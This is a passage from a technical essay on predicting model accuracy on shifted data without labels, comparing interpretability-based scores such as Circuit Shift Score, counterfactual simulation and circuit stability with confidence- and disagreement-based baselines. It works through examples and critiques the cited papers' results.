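| E | 0.01 | 5 | 0.15 | 3 | 4 |

The squared gaps add up to 8, so Spearman's correlation between the rankings is 1 − 6 × 8 / (5 × 24), or 0.6. Subtracting this from 1 gives a distance of 0.4. Half of the squared-gap total comes from edge E, which hardly mattered on familiar images but ranks third in importance on new ones. If only A and B had swapped places, the distance would be 0.1. If every weight had doubled, the distance would be 0, because it depends only on the order of the weights.

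This version of the score keeps every edge, which avoids the pruning thresholds that make extracted circuits so unstable. Its weakness is that an edge moving from 1,000th place to 1,010th adds as much to the distance as one moving from 1st to 11th. A real network has many edges with tiny weights, and their order probably changes by chance from one batch to the next. A developer would want to know how large the score gets between two batches of familiar images before drawing much from its value on new ones.

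Peng and colleagues tried six distances, three that compare the lists of edge weights and three that compare the shapes of the graphs. The three based on edge weights did much better, and the one that ranks the weights did best. Because the team compared the six distances on the same data they used to test competing methods, the best distance's lead over those methods is probably slightly overstated.

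### What confidence already gives

The main competing method is average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses only the model's output. It starts with labelled images that resemble the training data but were not in it. If the model gets 80% of these right, ATC finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 80% of the images, say 0.7. If the model's confidence then exceeds 0.7 on 55% of the new images, ATC estimates its accuracy on them as 55%.

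The method needs only the share of images above the confidence threshold to keep matching the share the model gets right, even if the model gets some images above the threshold wrong. It works well if the model becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate, but it fails if the model makes more mistakes on a new kind of image while staying as confident as before.

Peng's team compared their score with ATC and several other output-based measures on four datasets. For each dataset, they used a single model and tested how well each measure tracked its accuracy across many changed sets of images. The table gives Spearman's correlation and R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. MDE is another output-based measure.

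| Dataset | What changes | Changed sets | Circuit Shift Score, Spearman | Best rival, Spearman | Circuit Shift Score, R² | Best rival, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | From sketches to photographs, cartoons and paintings | 9 | 0.983 | 0.617 (ATC) | 0.912 | 0.645 |
| FMoW | Region and period of satellite images | 10 | 0.750 | 0.717 (MDE) | 0.723 | 0.428 |
| Camelyon17 | Patient and hospital of tissue slides | 34 | 0.807 | 0.273 (MDE) | 0.519 | 0.036 |
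| ImageNet | Blur, snow, frost, drawings and newly collected photographs | 27 | 0.961 | 0.957 (ATC) | 0.953 | 0.942 |

The PACS correlation of 0.983 is less impressive than it looks. It means that the score ranked the nine sets correctly except for swapping two neighbors. But the nine sets come from only three styles, each of which the team split at random into three, and a random guess would put three styles in the right order one time in six. The score also got the order within each style nearly right, which is surprising because random thirds of the same style should differ only by chance. If the styles were far apart in accuracy and the score ordered the sets within each style at random, a result this good would occur about 3% of the time. Perhaps the score does detect which third happened to contain harder images.

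Camelyon17 is the more convincing case because each slide comes from a different patient, 30 of the 34 come from hospitals that supplied no training slides, and the output-based measures are close to useless. A score that orders the slides with a correlation of 0.807 would be valuable to a hospital with no labels. But with an R² of 0.519, about half of the variation in accuracy between slides is unexplained, so a prediction for any one slide could be well off.

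Confidence sometimes works on medical images. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a label-free, confidence-based indicator that effectively signals falling performance on pathology images. The result on Camelyon17 may therefore depend on the model or the kind of change.

On ImageNet, the methods perform almost equally well. ATC is slightly ahead on Kendall's correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order), at 0.861 against 0.855. A likely reason is that 25 of the 27 changed sets consist of five kinds of blur or weather effect at five strengths. As the effect gets stronger, confidence and accuracy probably fall together, and ATC relies on this relationship. A developer who expected only this sort of change would gain nothing from the extra computation.

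Peng and colleagues report a 34.1% advantage over existing measures, which is the difference between an average of 0.811 for their score and 0.470 for ATC. These averages combine R² and both rank correlations over the four datasets. A second version of their abstract gives the advantage as 45.3%. The averages are not much use for deciding whether to adopt the method, because the advantage ranges from almost nothing on ImageNet to very large on Camelyon17. The results also cover only one model per dataset, so they can't show how much the correlation would vary between models.

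### Setting the alarm

A distance of 0.4 between rankings is not an accuracy, so a developer still has to decide what distance is worrying. Peng's team sets the threshold in four steps:

1. Choose the lowest acceptable accuracy, called δ.
2. Apply 39 artificial corruptions to familiar images. Nine change the style, for example by making the image look like a cartoon or an embossing. The other 30 are fog, frost, snow, defocus blur and two kinds of noise, each at five strengths.
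3. Measure the model's accuracy and the Circuit Shift Score under each corruption.
4. Find the corruption under which accuracy is closest to δ, and use its score as the alarm threshold.

Suppose the minimum acceptable accuracy, δ, is 85%, and accuracy under moderate fog is 84% with a score of 0.12. The system would then raise an alarm whenever a new batch scored above 0.12. The developer needs labels for the familiar images to set this threshold, but monitoring new batches requires none. The corrupted copies can reuse the original labels, because adding fog to a picture of a dog doesn't change the correct label.

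Calibrating on corrupted images works only if the relation between score and accuracy is the same for a new hospital as for artificial fog, which is far from certain. For alarms where acceptable accuracy was between 80% and 90%, Peng and colleagues report an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) about 45% better than the best competing method's. But three of the corruptions used for calibration (snow, frost and defocus blur) also make up 15 of the 27 changed sets for ImageNet. The ImageNet threshold is therefore partly tuned on the kinds of change it is tested on, whereas a hospital can't count on the calibration set including the kinds of change it will face.

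Banerjee and colleagues list the average error of accuracy estimates based on the Circuit Shift Score. It is 2.1 percentage points on PACS, 5.3 on Office-Home (pictures of household and office objects) and 10.0 on DomainNet, which has 345 classes and six styles of image. With an error of 10 points, a system that should warn when accuracy falls below 85% might give no warning at 75%.

The method requires a moderate amount of computation. On one Nvidia A6000 graphics card, Peng and colleagues needed 123 milliseconds to run 32 images through a mid-sized vision transformer and 1,585 milliseconds to extract a circuit from them, about 13 times as long. Comparing the circuits took another 52 milliseconds, regardless of the number of images. At those speeds, extracting a circuit from 10,000 images would take a little over eight minutes, compared with about 38 seconds to run them through the model.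 A simpler gradient estimate would make extraction about five times faster, but it was somewhat less faithful on ImageNet. Even the slower version seems fast enough for a nightly check on a sample of the day's images.

Because the score describes the whole batch, such a check couldn't identify which slides the model had misread. But if the score rose after a scanner change, a hospital could pay a pathologist to label a few hundred slides. If a batch were half familiar images and half images the model can't handle, averaging the weights would obscure the difference between them, and a developer might have to split the batch by scanner or hospital to find the problem.

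### Harmful and harmless changes

A monitor that tracks a model's internal routes will raise false alarms if the model reaches right answers on new data by a different route. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that this could happen. In its language-model experiments, circuits extracted from inputs in one frequency band usually worked about as well on inputs from other bands. Two extracted circuits can therefore differ and still work about as well on each other's data.

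Disagreement between models offers a more direct test. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), based on the idea that models which fit familiar data equally well can still disagree on new data. Before deployment, D3M draws many samples from held-out familiar data and records how often the models disagree on each, which gives a normal range. After deployment, it compares the models' disagreement on a batch of unlabelled inputs with that range.

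When every input has one correct label and two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of a batch, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so one of them gets at least 15% wrong. A harmless change, such as slightly brighter photographs that every model still classifies correctly, doesn't change how often they disagree. The method has a statistical guarantee that limits false alarms under harmless changes, and it doesn't require keeping the training data at hand, which matters when the data are medical records.

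Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same images may have learned the same shortcut. If they recognize cows by the grass they stand on, for example, they will agree on a wrong answer when a cow appears on a beach. In principle, a change in how a model processes the image internally could reveal this kind of error even when confidence and disagreement do not. Testing this would require running both the Circuit Shift Score and D3M on a dataset where several models fail together.

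### Choosing a model before deployment

Researchers also use circuits to decide which model to deploy. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) had already linked stable circuits in language models to good performance on unseen data (generalization). For image models, Peng and colleagues propose Dependency Depth Bias, the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight of a model's deep connections to that of its shallow ones. A higher value means that the model relies more on its later layers, where features tend to be more abstract. When used to rank models by accuracy on new styles in PACS, the measure achieved a correlation of 0.897, compared with 0.878 for accuracy on familiar images. The gain is small, and the result depends on which connections the team counts as deep and which as shallow.

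Dependency Depth Bias uses unlabelled images from the new setting. The Circuit Alignment Score of Banerjee and colleagues is for cases where there are none. It needs training data from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings. For each class and each domain, the team extracts the circuit that the model uses. They then measure the similarity κ of each pair of circuits from two domains, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, with a function that compares the structure of graphs. With c classes, this gives a table of similarities:

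S_ij = κ(circuit for class i in domain 1, circuit for class j in domain 2)

The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average for different classes:

CAS = (1/c) Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

For example, we might compare a model's circuits for dogs and horses in photographs with its circuits for them in cartoons. If the two dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8, the two horse circuits 0.6, and the two dog–horse pairs 0.3 and 0.1, the score is the same-class average minus the different-class average, or 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the dog similarity fell to 0.4, the score would fall to 0.3, because the model would be using a different circuit to recognize cartoon dogs. The score would also fall to 0.3 if both dog–horse similarities rose to 0.4, because the circuits for the two animals would have become hard to tell apart. Since both problems give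 the same score, we need the table of similarities to distinguish them.

The rank correlation of 0.88 for this score comes from 48 models, each with a different combination of four architectures, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. The team trained each model on three of the PACS styles and compared the score between those three styles with the model's accuracy on the fourth. The correlation was 0.82 on Office-Home and 0.79 on DomainNet.

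The figure of 0.58 is for centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. In this test, Banerjee and colleagues applied CKA to lists of numbers derived from the extracted circuits, not to activations. The result shows that their way of comparing circuits works better than CKA on the same circuits, but it doesn't show that activations contain less information about accuracy on new data.

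Ordinary accuracy on held-out images from the familiar domains, which any developer would already have measured, is a stronger baseline. Its rank correlation was 0.73 on PACS, 0.68 on Office-Home and 0.62 on DomainNet. The Circuit Alignment Score is still clearly better, though the practical gain may be modest. With cartoons as the unseen style, a developer trying the 48 models in ranked order would have reached the best one within the first five using the circuit score and within the first seven using ordinary accuracy.

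Part of the correlation also seems to have little to do with circuits staying the same across domains. When the team calculated the score from a single training domain, every same-class similarity compared a circuit with itself and was always 1, so the score could reflect only how distinct the classes' circuits were from each other. Its correlation with accuracy on new data was still between about 0.39 and 0.52. Adding domains raised the correlation a great deal, so the comparison across domains appears to contribute most of the signal.

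The score requires no data or labels from the new setting, but it does require images from several familiar domains, grouped by domain and by class. The grouping by class presumably relies on the training labels. The extraction method also involves training small extra components on those images, so it is misleading for Banerjee and colleagues to describe the method as working from weights alone. The score also has to be converted into an estimate of accuracy, since a model with a score of 0.65 got 89.4% of new images right and one with 0.49 got 77.8%. The paper lists an average error of 2.14 percentage points for predictions from the score on PACS, but the conversion requires known accuracies on some new domains, and measuring those takes labels.

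The method doesn't use the images a model processes after deployment, so it can't warn of problems with them. Banerjee and colleagues recommend using it alongside ordinary validation to help choose models, and they caution that a high score is not evidence that any individual prediction is correct.

### Does the theory explain the result?

Banerjee and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that their score should rank models correctly. They prove that if a model's average score over all possible domains is higher than another's, a sample of M domains will probably put the two in the right order. The chance of getting the order wrong is at most

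σ² / (M m²)

where m is the difference between the two models' average scores and σ² is how much that difference varies between domains. If σ equals m, three domains give a bound of one in three, which is not very reassuring, and PACS and Office-Home have only three training domains each. In the experiments, mistakes did become rarer as the number of domains grew.

This result is about scores. Its connection with accuracy depends on a separate assumption that whenever one model is more accurate than another on average across domains, it also has the higher average score. The team doesn't prove this, but offers the correlation of 0.88 as experimental support. Taken literally, the assumption allows no exceptions, and a correlation of 0.88 implies quite a few. If average scores and accuracies jointly follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, roughly one pair of models in seven would be in the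 wrong order, or about 170 of the 1,128 pairs. Some of these would come from having only three domains. The experiment supports a strong tendency, which is enough for a useful tool but doesn't establish the assumption.

The theoretical case against activations has a more basic problem. It relies on pairs of networks that produce the same activations through different circuits, with only one network's circuits staying stable across domains. Any method that uses only activations must give both networks the same score, but whether that is a fault depends on where the two networks agree.

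If two networks give the same answers on every possible input, they have the same accuracy on new data and should get the same score. A method that gives them different scores is reacting to a difference that doesn't affect accuracy. Different scores can also break the assumption that the more accurate network gets the higher score. Correcting one mistake in the lower-scoring network would make it the more accurate of the two, and the assumption would then fail unless the correction also raised its score above the other's.

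There is a similar tension with the claim that a network with perfect accuracy on all domains must have stable circuits. If someone could always reroute a network without changing any of its answers, they could reroute a perfect one until its circuits were no longer stable. The proof would have to rule this out.

Suppose instead that the networks agree only on familiar data. Their accuracy on other data can differ, and activations measured on familiar data can't reveal which network will do better. Banerjee and colleagues describe this situation in their introduction, although their formal condition is about models that compute the same function. On this reading, the argument is sound but applies only to methods limited to familiar data. A monitor that measures activations on the new images could detect that the two networks differ, as could one that only watched their outputs.

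An experiment with generated images supports the theory better. The team used an image generator to blend gradually from a painted style to a photographic one. For each blend, they trained new networks of four types and compared their circuits with those for pure painting. Similarity fell steadily as the style moved away from painting, for all four types and for three ways of comparing graphs. This shows that circuits differ more when the data differ more, but not that the difference harms accuracy.

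### When the score already contains the answer

A third approach appears to combine a description of the route with a strong result for single images. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, study convolutional networks, an older design for images in which each layer scans the picture with a set of filters. Each filter produces a channel. For a given class, the team multiplies a channel's average activation by how sensitive the class's score is to that channel. The resulting list of contributions is the decision pattern, p. The shift for an image x is

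DPS(x) = 1 − cos(p(x), average p for the class)

where the average comes from training images of the same class. The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. If the average pattern for cats is (3, 1, 0), an image with the pattern (6, 2, 0) has a shift of 0, while one with (0, 1, 3) has a shift of 0.9.

Deng and colleagues compared this with the generalization gap, which for a single image is the model's loss on it minus the average loss on training images of that class. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. The correlation was at least 0.78 for single images across several networks and three datasets, and nearly always above 0.8 when they included averages over classes and whole datasets. This looks much better than the results from other internal measures on single inputs.

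However, the class in the formula is the image's true class. When the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the method compares the channels' contributions to "cat" with those for a typical cat. The contributions will usually be odd, because the network found too little evidence of a cat to give the right answer. Calculating the score requires knowing that the picture shows a cat, so Decision Pattern Shift as defined is not label-free.

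Using the true class also makes a high correlation much less surprising. In many of these networks, a class's score is essentially the sum of the contributions to it, and the loss depends on that score. Deng and colleagues use this to derive an approximate linear relation between the gap and the summed change in contributions. The cosine ignores the overall size of the contributions, so the two quantities differ, but both largely measure how well the image supports its correct label.

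One way to avoid needing labels is to use the class that the network predicts. But a cat mistaken for a dog would then be compared with typical dogs, and might look ordinary. Cheng and colleagues' digit monitor also uses the predicted class, and it missed many of the network's errors. A label-free version of Decision Pattern Shift might do better, since it describes contributions instead of which neurons are on, but we can't tell from the published correlations how much of the signal would remain.

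The method is still informative for researchers who have labels. Deng's team corrupted the test images for a network trained on small photographs. Accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points with snow, 50 with blur and 70 with reduced contrast, and the shifts grew in the same order. Similar photographs from another collection produced almost no extra shift, and accuracy fell by less than 20 points. This fits the view that new data do not always lead to new processing. But the reference patterns need accurate labels. When the team gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, the correlation for single images in one network fell from 0.930 to 0.855.

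*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which cites Peng's work but moves from batches to single inputs in language models, raises the same question about hidden answers. It uses extra training to concentrate a behavior in a smaller circuit, then uses that circuit's margin between two candidate answers to rank the original model's errors. The median AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.645 for a circuit of equal size from the model without the extra training. But the original model's own margin would have an AUROC of 1, because its sign determines what counts as an error. That can be true only if the margin is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's, so calculating it requires knowing which answer is correct. A system in use would know only the size of the margin, which is a form of output confidence.

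## Checking whether a language model still uses a mechanism known to work

Huang and colleagues use a variable inside a language model to judge its answers without knowing the correct ones. They first work out how the model gets familiar questions right, then check whether it still works that way on a new question. If it doesn't, they expect that its answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Finding a variable by swapping activations

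One task is to name the country a city is in. The prompt is a list of records with the last country left blank, such as "Paris, France; Toronto, ...". A model could do this by reading "Toronto", forming an internal representation of Canada, and then writing "Canada". The middle step is a causal variable. If the model has this variable, changing the part of its activations that represents the country should change the answer to match.

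Researchers test this by swapping activations between inputs, which they call an interchange intervention. They run the model on the Toronto prompt (the source) and save its activations in one layer at the last token of "Toronto". Then they run it on a base prompt that asks about Lima and overwrite the activations at the same place with the saved ones. If those activations carry the country, the model should answer "Canada" rather than "Peru".

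Swapping all the activations would also carry over everything else the model represents about Toronto at that point. The team therefore uses Distributed Alignment Search, which learns a limited set of directions in the activations and swaps only what lies along them:

r_new = (I − P) r_base + P r_source

Here r is the list of activations, P keeps the part along the learned directions, and I − P keeps the rest. If there were only two activations and the first one held the country, a base of (3, 5) and a source of (7, 1) would give (7, 5). Training adjusts the directions until swaps give the expected answers on many pairs of prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps that give the expected answer. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, the main model in the study, swapping the country variable worked best around layers 13 and 14.

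### Counterfactual simulation

Now suppose a prompt gives two cities in Suriname as examples and then asks about Toronto. Counterfactual simulation tests the model's answer in four steps:

1. Run the model on this prompt and save both its answer and the country part of its activations.
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as the one about Lima, and swap in the saved country part.
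3. Check whether the model now gives the same answer as in step 1.
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The score is the share that give the same answer.

This estimates how strongly the variable V alone leads to the answer Y, averaged over everything else in the prompt, B:

P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

If the examples led the model to write "Suriname" while its country variable still represented Canada, the familiar prompts would produce "Canada", and the low score would be a warning. But if the model had learned the wrong country for a city, the familiar prompts would produce the same wrong answer, and the score would be high. So the method should be best at catching errors that the rest of the prompt introduces after the model has computed the variable.

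The results on cities fit this. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model got 89% of questions right, and the AUROC was 0.90 for output confidence and 0.93 for counterfactual simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the AUROC for output confidence fell to 0.69 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. Counterfactual simulation also reached 0.91 on familiar prompts, where many errors presumably come from not knowing the city. Perhaps an obscure city produces only a weak country signal, which can't override the signal in the familiar prompt.

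### Value probing

Value probing avoids the extra model runs that counterfactual simulation needs for every answer it checks. The team trains a linear classifier on the country part of the activations from correctly answered prompts to recognize which country each one represents. For a new prompt, the score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any country.

The idea is that a city should score lower if its activations fall between two countries or outside the range of all of them. This is more convincing for activations between two countries than for those outside the range, because a linear classifier can become more confident as a point moves further out.

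Value probing also does not take the model's answer into account. If the country variable clearly represents Canada but the model writes "Suriname", the score gives no warning. Value probing's AUROC was only 0.65 with the Suriname examples, and 0.60 even on familiar city prompts.

### Results on familiar and changed inputs

The other four tasks were the name task from the GPT-2 experiments, judging whether a price lies between two bounds, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. In the last task, the model sees a passage and must avoid revealing which book it comes from.

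For each task, the team made two altered versions that should not change the correct way to solve it. For example, they replaced American names with those of Chinese poets, and added a fifth exam option reading "The correct answer is A". They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, by 1 to 27 percentage points.

The main baselines were output confidence and a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict whether the answer will be right. Each table cell gives the AUROC on familiar inputs, then the average AUROC on the two changed versions.

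| Task | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.73 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.82 |
| Names | 0.94 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.53 | 1.00 → 0.91 | 0.80 → 0.71 |
| Cities | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.91 → 0.94 | 0.60 → 0.67 |
| Exam questions | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| Harry Potter | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.94 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

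Counterfactual simulation's performance drops much less than the probe's when the inputs change. It averages 0.86 over the ten changed versions, compared with 0.72 for confidence. A developer who knew in advance which existing method was best for each version would get 0.80, so the practical advantage of counterfactual simulation depends on how well the developer could have chosen among the existing methods.

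The near-perfect result on names may come partly from how the score is calculated. The causal variable is whether the answer is the first or second name, and Huang's team allows the expected position to come from either the model's answer or the test prompt. Working out the position from the prompt means solving the task, so a score calculated that way would include the correct answer, as Decision Pattern Shift did. The city task doesn't have this problem because the comparison is with the model's own answer.

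### What someone has to know first

Neither method works until someone has found the mechanism. Huang's team took the mechanism from earlier research and trained the swap directions on 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. Both methods therefore need labels showing which familiar answers are right, and value probing also requires knowing which value each one represents.

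Neither method needs labels for the new inputs. Unlike the probe, they also don't need examples of wrong answers, which is an advantage where errors are rare. But the team seems to have chosen the layers by their AUROC, and calculating that requires some wrong answers. A developer who had none might get worse results.

Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computation. An answer of N tokens takes N runs of the model, and checking it against K familiar prompts takes about N × K more, so the team skipped the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a 13-billion-parameter one, counterfactual simulation scored 0.88 on familiar cities, while confidence scored at most 0.65.

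### Circuits that change from one subtask to the next

Huang and colleagues check one variable. Sun compares whole circuits, and asks whether a model uses the same one throughout a task. The comparison uses a soft circuit. Like the Circuit Shift Score, it keeps every edge e and weights it by the effect of removing it, but here the effect is measured against the expected output y:

c(e) = average over examples of [L(M without e (x), y) − L(M(x), y)]

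L measures how far the model's output on input x is from y. Sun splits a task into subtasks and estimates a soft circuit for each. For every pair of subtasks, Sun then calculates Spearman's correlation between their two rankings of edges. Circuit stability is the average of these correlations. A model is ε-stable if this average stays above ε for every way of splitting the task under consideration.

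In the arithmetic study, Gemma-2 2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths. With a correlation threshold of 0.6 for counting two circuits as equivalent, the subtasks fell into about five groups. Sums with the longer number first were mostly in a different group from sums with the longer number second, although a model with a general method for addition should treat the two orders alike. Accuracy also differed between subtasks in different groups. The model got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% in the opposite order. It got 67% right with two six-digit numbers, but 22% when the second number had seven digits.

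This supports a link between inconsistent circuits and failures to generalize, but a consistent circuit can also fail. Sums of two equally long numbers formed a single group, and accuracy within it fell from 94% at two digits to 22% at eight. Sun finds that the decline follows a smooth curve, as it would if small errors compounded with each extra digit. A developer could have predicted the decline by extending the curve, but an alarm for changed circuits would probably not have gone off.

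The Boolean study used phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In expressions containing only "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses never changes the answer, so a model that processes them correctly does not need different circuits. Yet when Sun added parentheses, phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits and its performance fell by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the answer. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but its performance did not drop.

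So the same observation accompanied failure in one case and success in the other. Sun accepts this and argues that stability is desirable only when the task requires it. That is reasonable for research on Boolean logic, but a monitor would have to determine for each new input whether a change of circuit was appropriate.

*Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, builds a similar expectation about the task into its score. The score uses activation swaps to measure how consistently a model's internal representations respond when one component of the input changes. Across four transformer designs and two language benchmarks, it had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts. Like circuit stability, the score helps in judging a model as a whole rather than a single answer.

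### Attention patterns that predict a rule without producing it

All of these methods measure the effect of intervening on the model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether intervention is necessary. It extends *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), which found that simple observation could predict how small models handle new strings of parentheses.

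For the larger study, the team trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject such strings. Every training string was either properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore learn to check the nesting or just to count, and get at least 99% right with either rule. Strings like )( show which rule it learned, because they have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested.

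The researchers used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that distinguish places where the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones. A properly nested string has no such places. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

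On models held back for testing, the heads gave an AUROC of 0.85. Model size and training settings alone gave 0.95, because they largely determined the rule a model learned. The heads did better when the team tested on a combination of depth and training settings that was missing from the data used for fitting. They gave 0.73, compared with 0.54 for size and training settings alone.

The team then replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens. This made models follow the nesting rule less if they had heads that consistently attend to the violations, and more if they had a second type of head, whose attention to them depends on how the string ends. Heads of the second type were about as good a sign that a model follows the nesting rule as heads of the first type, although they were suppressing that behavior.

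The reversal appeared when the team sorted heads by what they did on the new strings, but the prediction relies on heads found on familiar strings. When the team sorted heads by what they did on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule, as it would if the heads supported the rule. A quarter of the second type also switched to favoring violations on new strings.

The team found simpler evidence in a second task, using 79 models that turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the right question begins with the main auxiliary verb, "Does", but a model that always moves the first auxiliary would begin with "Doesn't". Moving the main auxiliary and moving the first one both gave the right answer on all the training sentences. Attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary predicted which models would get the new sentences right,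 with an AUROC of 0.76, yet disabling those heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Other parts of the network may have compensated for the disabled heads, but the heads predicted accuracy whether or not they contributed to it.

### Does a predictor have to be causal?

These findings are compatible. Huang's team argues that causal variables are the most robust predictors, while Li and colleagues show that a pattern can predict behavior without being the mechanism behind it. A barometer, for example, predicts storms without causing them, but its readings mislead when it is carried up a mountain, because air pressure also falls with altitude. We have reason to expect a signal to stay informative when the inputs change if it is part of how the model reaches its answers, but if it is only correlated with them, we have to test whether it does.

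The best evidence for preferring causal variables comes from using the same probe at different places in the model. Averaged over the ten changed versions in Huang and colleagues' study, the probe's AUROC was 0.78 at the causal variable, 0.71 at the last prompt token and 0.68 at places with no known role in the task. There are exceptions, such as the reworded name task, where the probe got 0.75 from activations with no known role and 0.67 from the causal variable.

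A causal effect on the answer isn't enough either. Huang's team found representations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but only weakly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computes them just as easily when it goes on to make a mistake. In the city task, for instance, the model must represent the word "Toronto" to answer correctly, but that representation doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

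*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues for stricter standards. It distinguishes evidence that two things occur together from evidence about what happens when someone intervenes, and objects that researchers often report the first as the second. This is a good objection to calling an attention pattern the model's algorithm. It is a weaker objection to using the pattern as a warning, which requires only that the pattern stay correlated with whether the output is reliable. The paper also accepts that an intervention on some inputs doesn't by itself justify claims about others.

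In Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A developer who rejected a signal because ablating it had no effect on familiar data could be discarding a good predictor, and possibly a causal one. It makes more sense to choose a warning by how well it predicts errors on several kinds of changed input, and to treat causal evidence as a reason to expect it to work on new kinds. However, Li's team predicted which rule a whole model would follow, so their results don't show that a non-causal pattern can identify individual wrong answers.

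### Tasks with no written-down mechanism

Counterfactual simulation works best when researchers know the rule and the variable has few possible values. Exam questions are an intermediate case, because researchers have a good idea of how models select an option but not of how they work out the answer to a question about abstract algebra or international law. Huang's team swaps the variable that represents the position of the chosen option, so a model that reasons badly but settles firmly on the wrong option would pass the check. This may be why, on familiar questions, the method does no better than the model's confidence.

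In the Harry Potter task, the variable is whether to refuse. This should carry over to other settings better than a country variable, since a model can refuse almost any request. With longer passages, counterfactual simulation did worse than confidence in the answer itself (AUROC 0.86 versus 0.93), but with a reworded prompt it did slightly better than the best confidence score (0.77 versus 0.74).

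Huang and colleagues suggest that automated tools could propose mechanisms for researchers to test, and that developers could make models write in more structured forms. A model drafting a medical record, for example, could insert references to fields in the patient's data, and each reference would give the method a variable to check. That seems workable for records and forms. Applying the method to advice about a contract dispute seems much harder, because there is no obvious way to insert the advice into another conversation and no expected output if someone did.

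Another option is to turn an open-ended output into a closed question, such as asking the model whether a program is correct. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses Distributed Alignment Search to look for the variable behind the model's yes-or-no verdict, training only on programs for which that verdict was right. It then swaps the variable into other prompts and derives two scores. The first measures how strongly the swap pushes the other verdicts towards "yes" and is used to predict whether the program works. The second measures how consistently the other verdicts change to match the original and is used to predict whether the original verdict is right. The paper notes that successful swaps show that the variable controls the verdict, not that the verdict is accurate. A model that has misunderstood what the program is for could have a clear verdict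 variable and still be wrong.

Sun tried to avoid relying on a known structure by splitting a set of sports statements into five random parts. For both models tested, circuits were more similar across the parts, and accuracy was higher, when the model reasoned in writing before answering. But random parts of one dataset all test the same task, so the similarity mainly reflects how much the estimated circuits vary between samples. Sun acknowledges that the parts aren't true subtasks.

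*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tested more broadly whether reading activations helps in open-ended settings. Researchers at Anthropic gave AI agents a transcript and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. No agent with a tool for reading the model's activations judged the claims better than an agent with only the transcript. The study was about the effects of prompt edits, not errors, and its tools were general-purpose, so it doesn't count against counterfactual simulation on tasks with a known variable. But it does suggest that access to activations adds little when nobody knows which variable to look for.

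## Withholding an answer when the internal computation is fragile

A developer who doesn't know which internal variable to check can still switch off a few of the network's components at random and see whether the answer changes. If it often changes, the system can withhold the answer or pass the question to a person. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how many wrong answers the system holds back for each correct one.

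### Coverage and error

Suppose a system ranks ten answers by a score, from most to least trusted, and four of the ten are wrong. The table shows what happens as the system gives more of the answers, starting with the most trusted.

| Coverage | Answer added | Errors so far | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | Wrong | 1 | 33% |
| 40% | Right | 1 | 25% |
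| 50% | Right | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | Right | 1 | 17% |
| 70% | Wrong | 2 | 29% |
| 80% | Right | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | Wrong | 3 | 33% |
| 100% | Wrong | 4 | 40% |

Withholding the four least trusted answers lowers the error rate from 40% to 17% and loses only one right answer. A stricter threshold raises the error rate at first, because it withholds more right answers while the third most trusted answer, which is wrong, remains. Removing that error using this score alone would leave the system answering only two questions.

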